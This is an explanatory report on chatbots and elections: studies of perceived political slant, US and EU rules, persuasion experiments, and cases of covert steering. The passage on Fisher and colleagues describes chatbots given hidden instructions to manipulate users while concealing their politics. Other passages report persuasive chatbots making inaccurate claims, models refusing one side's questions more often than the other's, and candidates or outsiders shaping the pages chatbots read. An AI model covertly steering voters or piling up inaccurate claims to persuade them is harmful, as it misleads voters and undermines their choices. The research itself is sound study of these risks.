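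The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, readers found them more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A developer can therefore reduce perceived slant without retraining the model.

Perceived slant is a useful measure because a voter who finds a chatbot partisan may stop using it or be on guard against its arguments. But readers can mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. In the school loan example, opponents who trust their own leaflet would probably rate the auditor's figure as slanted towards the loan. A chatbot designed to get the best possible rating might then leave the figure out. Most of the study's topics involved a trade-off between values, where this danger is smaller than for questions about a candidate's voting record.

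In June 2026, the Washington Post repeated the exercise with newer models and a reporter as the judge. Schaul asked for answers of no more than 30 words to the researchers' questions, and recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* give the shares for each model:

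| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

(The 3% and 17% for GPT-5.5 assume 30 questions, of which Schaul found one with only a right-leaning answer.)

Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab developed and advertises as having "conservative principles", gave far more left-only than right-only answers. This suggests that a developer's political aims don't easily override the other influences on a model, though the result comes from a small set of questions.

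Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models, but they are balanced in different ways. Gemini usually put both positions into the same answer. Grok took one side in nearly three-quarters of its answers, and the left-leaning and right-leaning ones nearly cancelled out. Grok is therefore fairly neutral across all its answers combined, but a voter who asks it only about the death penalty may get a one-sided answer.

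Gemini's approach also has a drawback. It was the only model to offer arguments on both sides even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. A rule based on public support would give different results again. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported.

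The companies dispute these findings. OpenAI could not replicate them, Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more space to add context. The 30-word limit probably did matter. When Fisher and colleagues asked GPT-4o political opinion questions without such a limit, it presented several reasonable viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. But they used an older model and different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone. Gemini also presented both sides within 30 words nearly every time. The limit seems to show which argument a model prioritizes, and for most of the models this was usually a left-leaning one.

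The Post's results and Anthropic's 95% can therefore both be correct. Anthropic mostly tests how the model responds when users reveal a side or ask it to argue for one, while the Post tested which side the model argues for when users express no preference. The Post's test is closer to an undecided voter's situation, but such a voter would normally get a much longer answer. Schaul also used the developer interface with the Post's own system prompt, not the public chatbots. A model may also adapt its answers to who appears to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with survey questions. If so, part of the measured slant comes from the test itself.

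### When there are more than two sides

All these tests compare two sides, Democrats and Republicans or liberals and conservatives. In a country with many parties, a chatbot could pass them and still give badly skewed advice. In the Dutch case, the chatbots almost never recommended some parties. Someone who counted only left and right would have missed this, because 30% for the PVV against 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA looks fairly balanced.

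Comparing every party with every other takes many more prompts. With n parties, the number of pairs is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

A paired-prompt test with 150 topics needs 150 pairs of prompts in a two-party system. The fifteen parties in the Dutch parliament form 105 pairs, so comparing every pair once on each topic would take 15,750 pairs of prompts. A tester could reduce that number by comparing only neighbouring parties, but deciding which parties are neighbours is itself a political judgement.

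A single left-right scale can also hide a chatbot's omission of a party. Suppose the scale runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Germany's BSW might score −1 on economics and +1 on immigration, for an average of 0, the same as a centrist party that scores 0 on both. A chatbot that often mentioned the centrist party but never the BSW would look balanced. The Danish team reduced this problem by mapping models' answers along two political dimensions, according to the University of Copenhagen.

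Both developers acknowledge some of this. Anthropic says that its test focuses on current American politics and that other measures of bias could give quite different results. OpenAI tested in American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Even if that holds, someone must list the sides before multi-party advice can be tested for a fault like "covering one side". Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" for AI systems, which would describe a model's leanings on several scales, such as economic and social issues. The label would have separate versions for different countries and languages, so German voters would not have to rely on a score based on American politics.

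### From bans on advice to "objective by default"

Company policy has moved from refusal towards even-handedness. OpenAI (2024) said that ChatGPT was barred from recommending candidates or expressing political preferences in 2024. In its policy for 2026, OpenAI does not repeat this ban but commits to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". That wording leaves room for users to request a one-sided argument or advice based on their stated values. Just before the midterms, the Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT still rarely named a candidate.

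OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had already given a reason for this arrangement in 2023. According to Schaul, he said the company would make the default version as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let users personalise it, because "neutral" means different things to different people. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, the default version aims for uniform neutrality and the personalised version for reflective neutrality.

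Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 to discuss political topics without taking sides or trying to influence the user's views. These neutrality standards apply to Claude's own apps, but businesses that build on the model can configure it to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. A voter who uses Claude on another company's website can't assume the same standards apply.

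Other companies chose differently. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found in June that Google's default search still left out AI content for election queries, although Gemini and AI Mode in Search answered them. Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot Grok reportedly endorsed candidates readily.

Bernard also questions why OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals against a model in their bias tests. He doesn't think declining to discuss politics is obviously a form of political bias, unless one adopts the American right's framing of it as censorship. He has a point about refusals that apply to everyone. But a chatbot that refuses one side more often than the other is biased in the ordinary sense, as Fisher and colleagues note, and GPT-5 Mini's uneven refusals in Japan show that this happens. A fair test would measure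 the difference between the two sides' refusal rates separately from the total refusal rate.

### What the law requires

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order does not directly regulate what ChatGPT tells a voter at home, though a company that sells to the government may prefer to train one model for both government and public use. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This wording does not clearly cover a political tilt that a model picks up unintentionally from its training text.

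The order also left open how to measure bias. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall wrote that the administration's effort did not yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid sliding into government censorship. Guidance for federal agencies followed in December 2025, but it relies largely on vendors' documents and does not settle which of the competing tests is right. According to Schaul, the order also made Democrats fear that AI could start to lean right.

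The European Union regulates AI systems according to their purpose and does not demand neutrality as such. Its AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. *Recital 62* cites the risks of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law. Tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for scheduling a campaign's rallies, are exempt. Providers must assess a high-risk system's risks before selling it in the EU.

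These rules do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start date for this category as 2 December 2027. France's presidential election in spring 2027 will therefore take place before they apply.

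It is still unclear whether a general chatbot will fall within the high-risk category. The European Commission published its interpretation on 19 May 2026 in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of systems in the category, including a chatbot that a party builds to win support and an AI-based voter advice application (VAA) that presents the closest match. A traditional VAA may fall outside the category, because the Act does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI. An election authority's chatbot that neutrally tells people when and where to vote is outside the category.

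ChatGPT and Claude fall somewhere between these examples. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes the draft as saying that a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". Although general chatbots don't seem to meet that test, the draft exempts them only if they have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. It gives two examples of chatbots that do. One tells users clearly that it can't give any voting advice, and the other provides only neutral facts, such as voting procedures and links to the parties' official websites.

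A chatbot that compares two candidates on housing policy, or helps a voter choose between them, does neither of these things. EPD reads the draft as meaning that a general chatbot without safeguards could count as a voter advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so more explicitly in the final version, due by the end of 2026. If that reading prevails, refusing to give voting advice will be the safest course in Europe. But a model loses marks on OpenAI's own test for political refusals unless its rules give it a valid reason. OpenAI would then have to decide whether European law is such a reason, or run its chatbot differently in Europe and the United States.

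## Experiments in which a chatbot tries to change a voter's mind

Researchers have had tens of thousands of people discuss politics with a chatbot and recorded their views before and after, to test whether it changes their opinions, which counting its errors or one-sided answers can't show. When the researchers told the chatbot to argue for one side, participants usually moved towards that side, by about 3 to 14 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Chatbots with only their usual leaning moved people far less, and one preregistered experiment found no detectable effect.

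### How the experiments work

Participants first rate a candidate or a policy, for example from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). A computer then randomly assigns them either to a conversation with a persuasive chatbot or to a control group, which may chat about something non-political. Afterwards, everyone rates the candidate or policy again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a clear difference in their second ratings must come from the conversation.

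effect = (change in the persuasion group) − (change in the control group)

In an invented example, support for a school loan rises from 50 to 58 among people who talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and from 50 to 51 in the control group, so the effect is 7 points. The control group matters because people often change their answers slightly when asked again, perhaps because the first question made them think.

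The average change in points doesn't measure how many voters switched sides. If 100 voters all move from 20 to 23, the average rises by 3 points, but all of them still oppose the loan. If three of them move from 0 to 100 and the other 97 don't change, the average also rises by 3 points, but three voters switch sides.

### Candidates and ballot measures

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots in four real contests with about 6,500 participants (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Each participant exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular candidate or position while remaining polite and factual.

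| Contest | Approximate shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 3 points |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10 points |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 10 points |
| Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs, 2024 (strong opponents) | 15 points |

The differences between the contests are plausible, since most Americans had known Donald Trump for years and held firm opinions of him, while few people in Massachusetts can have thought much about legalising psychedelics. In the US experiment, the chatbots had more effect when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality. They also moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters, who had less room to move. When the researchers contacted the American participants again about 41 days later, roughly a third of the effect remained.

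*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, compares these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots probably had more influence per person, but the comparison is loose because a 3-point shift on a rating scale may change fewer than 3% of votes.

The chatbots persuaded mainly with facts and evidence. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. Preventing the chatbots from tailoring their arguments to the participant did not significantly reduce the effect.

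But not all of the chatbots' claims were true. The researchers had an AI search tool check 8,134 of them and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers and laypeople. The median claim scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy. Chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, in all three countries and with each of the 12 models tested. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Political bias in the AI fact-checker could also have contributed, although the comparison with human raters makes it unlikely to be the whole explanation.

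This asymmetry affects voters even when nobody intends to mislead them. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case for a conservative party may get more false claims than someone who asks for the best case for its rival. A test of even-handedness that doesn't check facts could miss this difference.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Each of 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which took about nine minutes.

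The researchers also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by AI instead of having a conversation. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a shift of about 10 points instead of 7 in both cases. An AI summary above search results is closer to the message, since voters read it without replying. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

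*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. Part of the disagreement may come from sample size, since reliably detecting a difference of 3 points takes a great many participants.

The two studies' findings on tailoring are closer. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases also details such as age and party. Tailoring added less than half a point on average. Model size mattered more, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

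Training chatbots specifically to persuade also made them more persuasive. The researchers built a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind, and at each turn the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. This method made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. A campaign group would therefore not need a big company's model or have to accept its safeguards.

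Giving the participant a lot of information was the most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less effective. Across all strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This correlation alone does not prove that the claims were responsible, but the Canadian and Polish experiments support that explanation, because removing facts removed most of the effect.

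Overall, the researchers' automated checker rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. However, the changes that led chatbots to make more claims also tended to lower the share that was accurate. When the newer GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training:

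| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

(The last row multiplies the two above it.)

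A participant in the most persuasive combination heard about seven times as many false claims as the average participant. But the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one by Lin and colleagues, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce 20 arguments for a position may run out of good ones. The danger for voters is that a long list of precise claims looks like careful research, and few would check 22 of them after a nine-minute conversation.

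### Signing a petition

Changing an answer on an opinion scale takes no effort. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots can also get people to act. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had recent models ask them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition.

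Talking to the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points, compared with the control group, in the second. But participants' average opinion of the petition in the second experiment improved by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (+16.2 percentage points). A combination of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, produced the most signatures (+23.7). The correlation between the two effects was close to zero across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, and weak across the eight strategies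 in the second. These tests could have missed a moderate connection because they compared so few versions and every strategy produced many signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already had. In an election, a chatbot might therefore win a party more votes by getting its sympathisers to vote than by converting its opponents. Nobody has shown this yet, and going to a polling station takes more effort than filling in a form during a paid survey.

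### Against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns already use human persuaders, which makes them a useful comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models argue for the same British policies in live text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win a £1,000 prize.

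| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

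The AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI seems to have won by supplying more material in each reply, which fits the earlier results on information. The experiment doesn't show how the AI would do against a canvasser on the doorstep, whom the voter can see and who can speak much faster than anyone types. In text chats, however, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

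### When the chatbot leans but nobody asked it to persuade

Most voters who ask a chatbot about a ballot want information rather than a debate. The studies closest to their situation use chatbots that favour one side but aren't told to persuade the user.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with strongly slanted chatbots. In it, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to GPT-3.5 about little-known topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen. The instructions for the two slanted versions also gave the chatbot a position on the topic and forbade words that would reveal its politics. This was manipulation, because it concealed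 the chatbot's political aim from the participants.

Participants mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% of opening messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants' messages asked for the chatbot's opinion. Still, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative ideas than those who talked to the neutral one. The liberal chatbot made Republicans less favourable to conservative ideas. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people to the left.

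In a second task, participants played a mayor who divides money between four services, and the chatbot commented on their plan. The table shows how their budgets changed afterwards, in percentage points.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

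Only half of these eight changes differed from those in the neutral group by more than chance could easily explain, but both groups moved towards the chatbot's politics on all four services. The slanted chatbots used the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as the safety of citizens or a fairer society.

The chatbots in this study were far more partisan than any mainstream product is by default. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had already tested ordinary models, while Joe Biden was still running against Trump. In that experiment, 695 registered voters discussed the two men's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been told to persuade anyone. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts instead. The conversations raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points more than writing did, depending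 on the model.

Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This figure can make the shift look larger than it was, because they counted anyone who leaned even slightly towards a candidate as that candidate's voter. A participant who moved from 50 to 51 changed from undecided to a Biden voter. The control group never talked to a chatbot, so the effect could have come from the models' leaning, from new information about Biden's policies or from a pleasant conversation. The three models were also lopsided by today's standards. In a separate test of 18 models, including these three, Potter and colleagues found that the models refused to answer 36% of questions about the drawbacks of Biden's policies but only 17% of those about the drawbacks of Trump's.

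A newer experiment separates the effect of a model's political leaning from the effect of telling it to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. That average includes conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for one side, which shifted opinions by more than 10 points compared with conversations without that instruction. When the model had no such instruction, the researchers detected no effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful.

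This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's ordinary political leaning does little to change minds in one conversation. It doesn't directly contradict Potter and colleagues, who studied candidates rather than policy issues and used older models. In another test, which may explain the missing effect, Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 political questions from real ChatGPT users to five newer models. A panel of other models judged these answers together with ChatGPT's originals and rated between 64% and 81% of them neutral, depending on the model, so most contained little that could sway readers. The result could be different on subjects where a model does take a side, or if the same slant recurs in many conversations.

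### Warnings and their side effects

If hidden aims make a chatbot more persuasive, telling people about them should make it less so. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 then tried to change participants' views on housing policy or another political question.

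The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points), or roughly 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in AI overall.

The evidence that the warning reduced persuasion is stronger than the evidence that it cut persuasion by half. Everyone in these experiments talked to a persuasive chatbot, usually one that argued against their initial view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time. Some of the change would therefore probably have occurred without any persuasion. The comparison between those who saw the warning and those who didn't is still fair, but the total change against which Orchinik and Rand measured the reduction may be somewhat off.

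*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more partisan warning. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds, some participants read a warning that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party, and some of these also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, with one of that party's politicians.

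| Message before the conversation | Average drop in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with Altman's photograph and politics | 0.86 |

The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28% and cut the share of participants who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw the message wrote more and argued back, as people often do when they think the other party is talking to them.

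In this case the chatbot was defending the experts' view, so the warning made participants less receptive to correction. It also lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general, while Orchinik and Rand's more neutral wording did not. A politician who calls every chatbot partisan could therefore make supporters harder both to manipulate and to inform. An ideal warning would make voters doubt false claims more than true ones, but neither experiment tested for that.

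Knowing about a bias also doesn't remove its influence. Just over half of the participants who used a slanted chatbot in the study by Fisher and colleagues recognised the slant, but their views shifted about as much as those of the others. This evidence is weaker than that from the two warning experiments, since the groups were small and participants judged the slant only after the conversation. Participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues even knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The effect of a warning banner might also fade as users see it every day, but the two warning experiments can't show whether it does because each involved a single conversation.

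### Paid attention and a single voice

Almost all the conditions in these experiments make it easier for the chatbot to persuade people. Researchers choose a political subject, pay participants to discuss it and measure their opinions again immediately afterwards, usually before a rival party, friend or newspaper can reply. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would hold such long, information-heavy discussions outside a survey. In everyday use, few people raise any given political topic with a chatbot.

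In Pew's October survey, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms. If a chatbot argued for the same candidate with every one of them and moved each by 2.9 points, as in the US presidential experiment, the average adult's rating of that candidate would rise by roughly 0.2 points. If a third of that lasted a month, the remaining rise would be less than 0.1 points. A shift that small could still decide a very close race, especially if undecided voters moved most, but it is far below the 16 points of the most persuasive combination. Part of the effect would cancel out if both campaigns used such chatbots.

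The experiments could also underestimate the risk in some situations. Most participants had one or two conversations, but a voter may consult the same chatbot many times during a campaign. Someone who asks a familiar assistant about a judge or a ballot measure also usually expects help and has not been warned that it might try to persuade them.

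## Covert steering in everyday use: reported cases and a field experiment

The company that runs a chatbot could secretly steer voters by changing its training or system prompt, and outsiders could do so by changing the web pages it retrieves. Both have already altered chatbots' political answers, although nobody has shown that this changed any votes. The best evidence on the potential effect comes from a field experiment with 3,160 American voters, in which eight weeks of hidden steering moved opinions about a tenth as much as one open conversation did.

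### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok on the social network X for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours it kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" there, even in answers about unrelated subjects such as sinus treatments.

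xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes. It was not the first time. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Grok itself told a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the subject, as SpaceDaily reports, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence of who gave them.

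The incident shows that one edited instruction can change what a chatbot tells people about politics, without retraining. It would have been a very poor attempt at covert persuasion, because users could hardly miss remarks unrelated to their questions. Political remarks that fitted the conversation would have been much harder to notice.

xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts. This lets outsiders look for political instructions, but it doesn't reveal what a company does in training, and readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

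### Candidates and the pages chatbots read

Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. When asked whom voters should support, one recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd had the same focus, so he added information about himself to his campaign website. The chatbot then changed its answer in his favour, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

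Nothing in the report suggests that Lloyd deceived anyone. Candidates have long described themselves in leaflets. But a voter reading a leaflet knows who wrote it, while a voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates may not realise that one of them supplied the material. Still, Lloyd's case is a single before-and-after comparison, and chatbots often answer the same question differently on different days.

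People in the new business of shaping chatbots' answers disagree with outside experts about how well it works. Lloyd used a tool from Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits young candidates. Its technology chief, Jordan Haines, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told the Times that the models change too much for anyone to control reliably. Both may be partly right. The research company Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia could reach a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. It also found that three chatbots all quoted "Fish. Family. Freedom.", the slogan of Alaska Senate candidate Mary Peltola, but the company could not explain why that slogan had caught on.

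The trade grew quickly during 2026. About six months before the midterms, the news site NOTUS found that most political operatives had hardly thought about chatbots. The liberal group American Bridge was a rare exception. By late October, Reuters had seen a strategy document written for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a reprint of the Reuters report, says the document was meant to get chatbots to present Minogue as the preferred choice on key issues. His campaign did not respond to questions, so it is unclear whether it carried out the plan.

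Someone with no campaign behind them can influence the answers just as much. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former Google manager, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for his website, the Ballot Brief. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that in the Washington Post's tests of voter guides, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. Ezrick wanted to inform voters and changed how the site works when the Post showed him its errors, but someone with worse intentions could have put false statements there on purpose.

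The site may have succeeded partly because AI tools could read it easily. Ballotpedia, an established reference site with a staff of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. The Washington firm Dewey Square Group found that far-right and highly unreliable websites were easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. Miyazaki and Hall suspected that a similar imbalance caused the advice to vote Communist in Japan, although that pattern persisted without web search.

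A false story can also reach chatbots before anyone has refuted it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. Almost 24 hours later, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation when asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Its author, Jessica Brandt, thinks the group may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. The voters most likely to see these answers had already heard the rumour and wanted to check it, so a wrong answer could be especially harmful.

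None of these reports measured what voters did afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as it is in experiments, there should be signs of it by now, and he finds none. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, because a one-point shift in a state legislative race would be almost impossible to trace to a chatbot.

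### Reaching voters and convincing them

To change a voter's mind, a message has to reach the voter, who then has to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller and apply it to AI. In its simplest form:

effect on the electorate = share of voters reached × average effect on those reached

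A conversation that moves people by 10 points but reaches 1% of voters changes the average by 0.1 points, while an advertisement that moves people by 1 point but reaches half of voters changes it by 0.5. Most persuasion experiments measure how much a message moves the people who receive it but not how many people it would reach, because the researchers pay everyone to take part.

Chen and colleagues first compared chatbots with human persuaders in two experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the other, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

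The researchers then estimated what it would cost to persuade voters outside a survey. In one trial, they ran ads on Meta's social networks offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
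| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper here mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its experimental effect in real life, while an advertisement would keep only 1%. That was the lowest estimate for advertisements from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would persuade a voter for about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots.

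Chatbots have also improved since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on two issues and found that the models outperformed campaign advertisements. But better arguments don't get people to listen to them, so voters are still difficult to reach.

These costs apply to a campaign that has to lure voters to its own chatbot. A company like OpenAI or Google already has users, so it only needs the subject to come up. The field experiment measured how often that happens.

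### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

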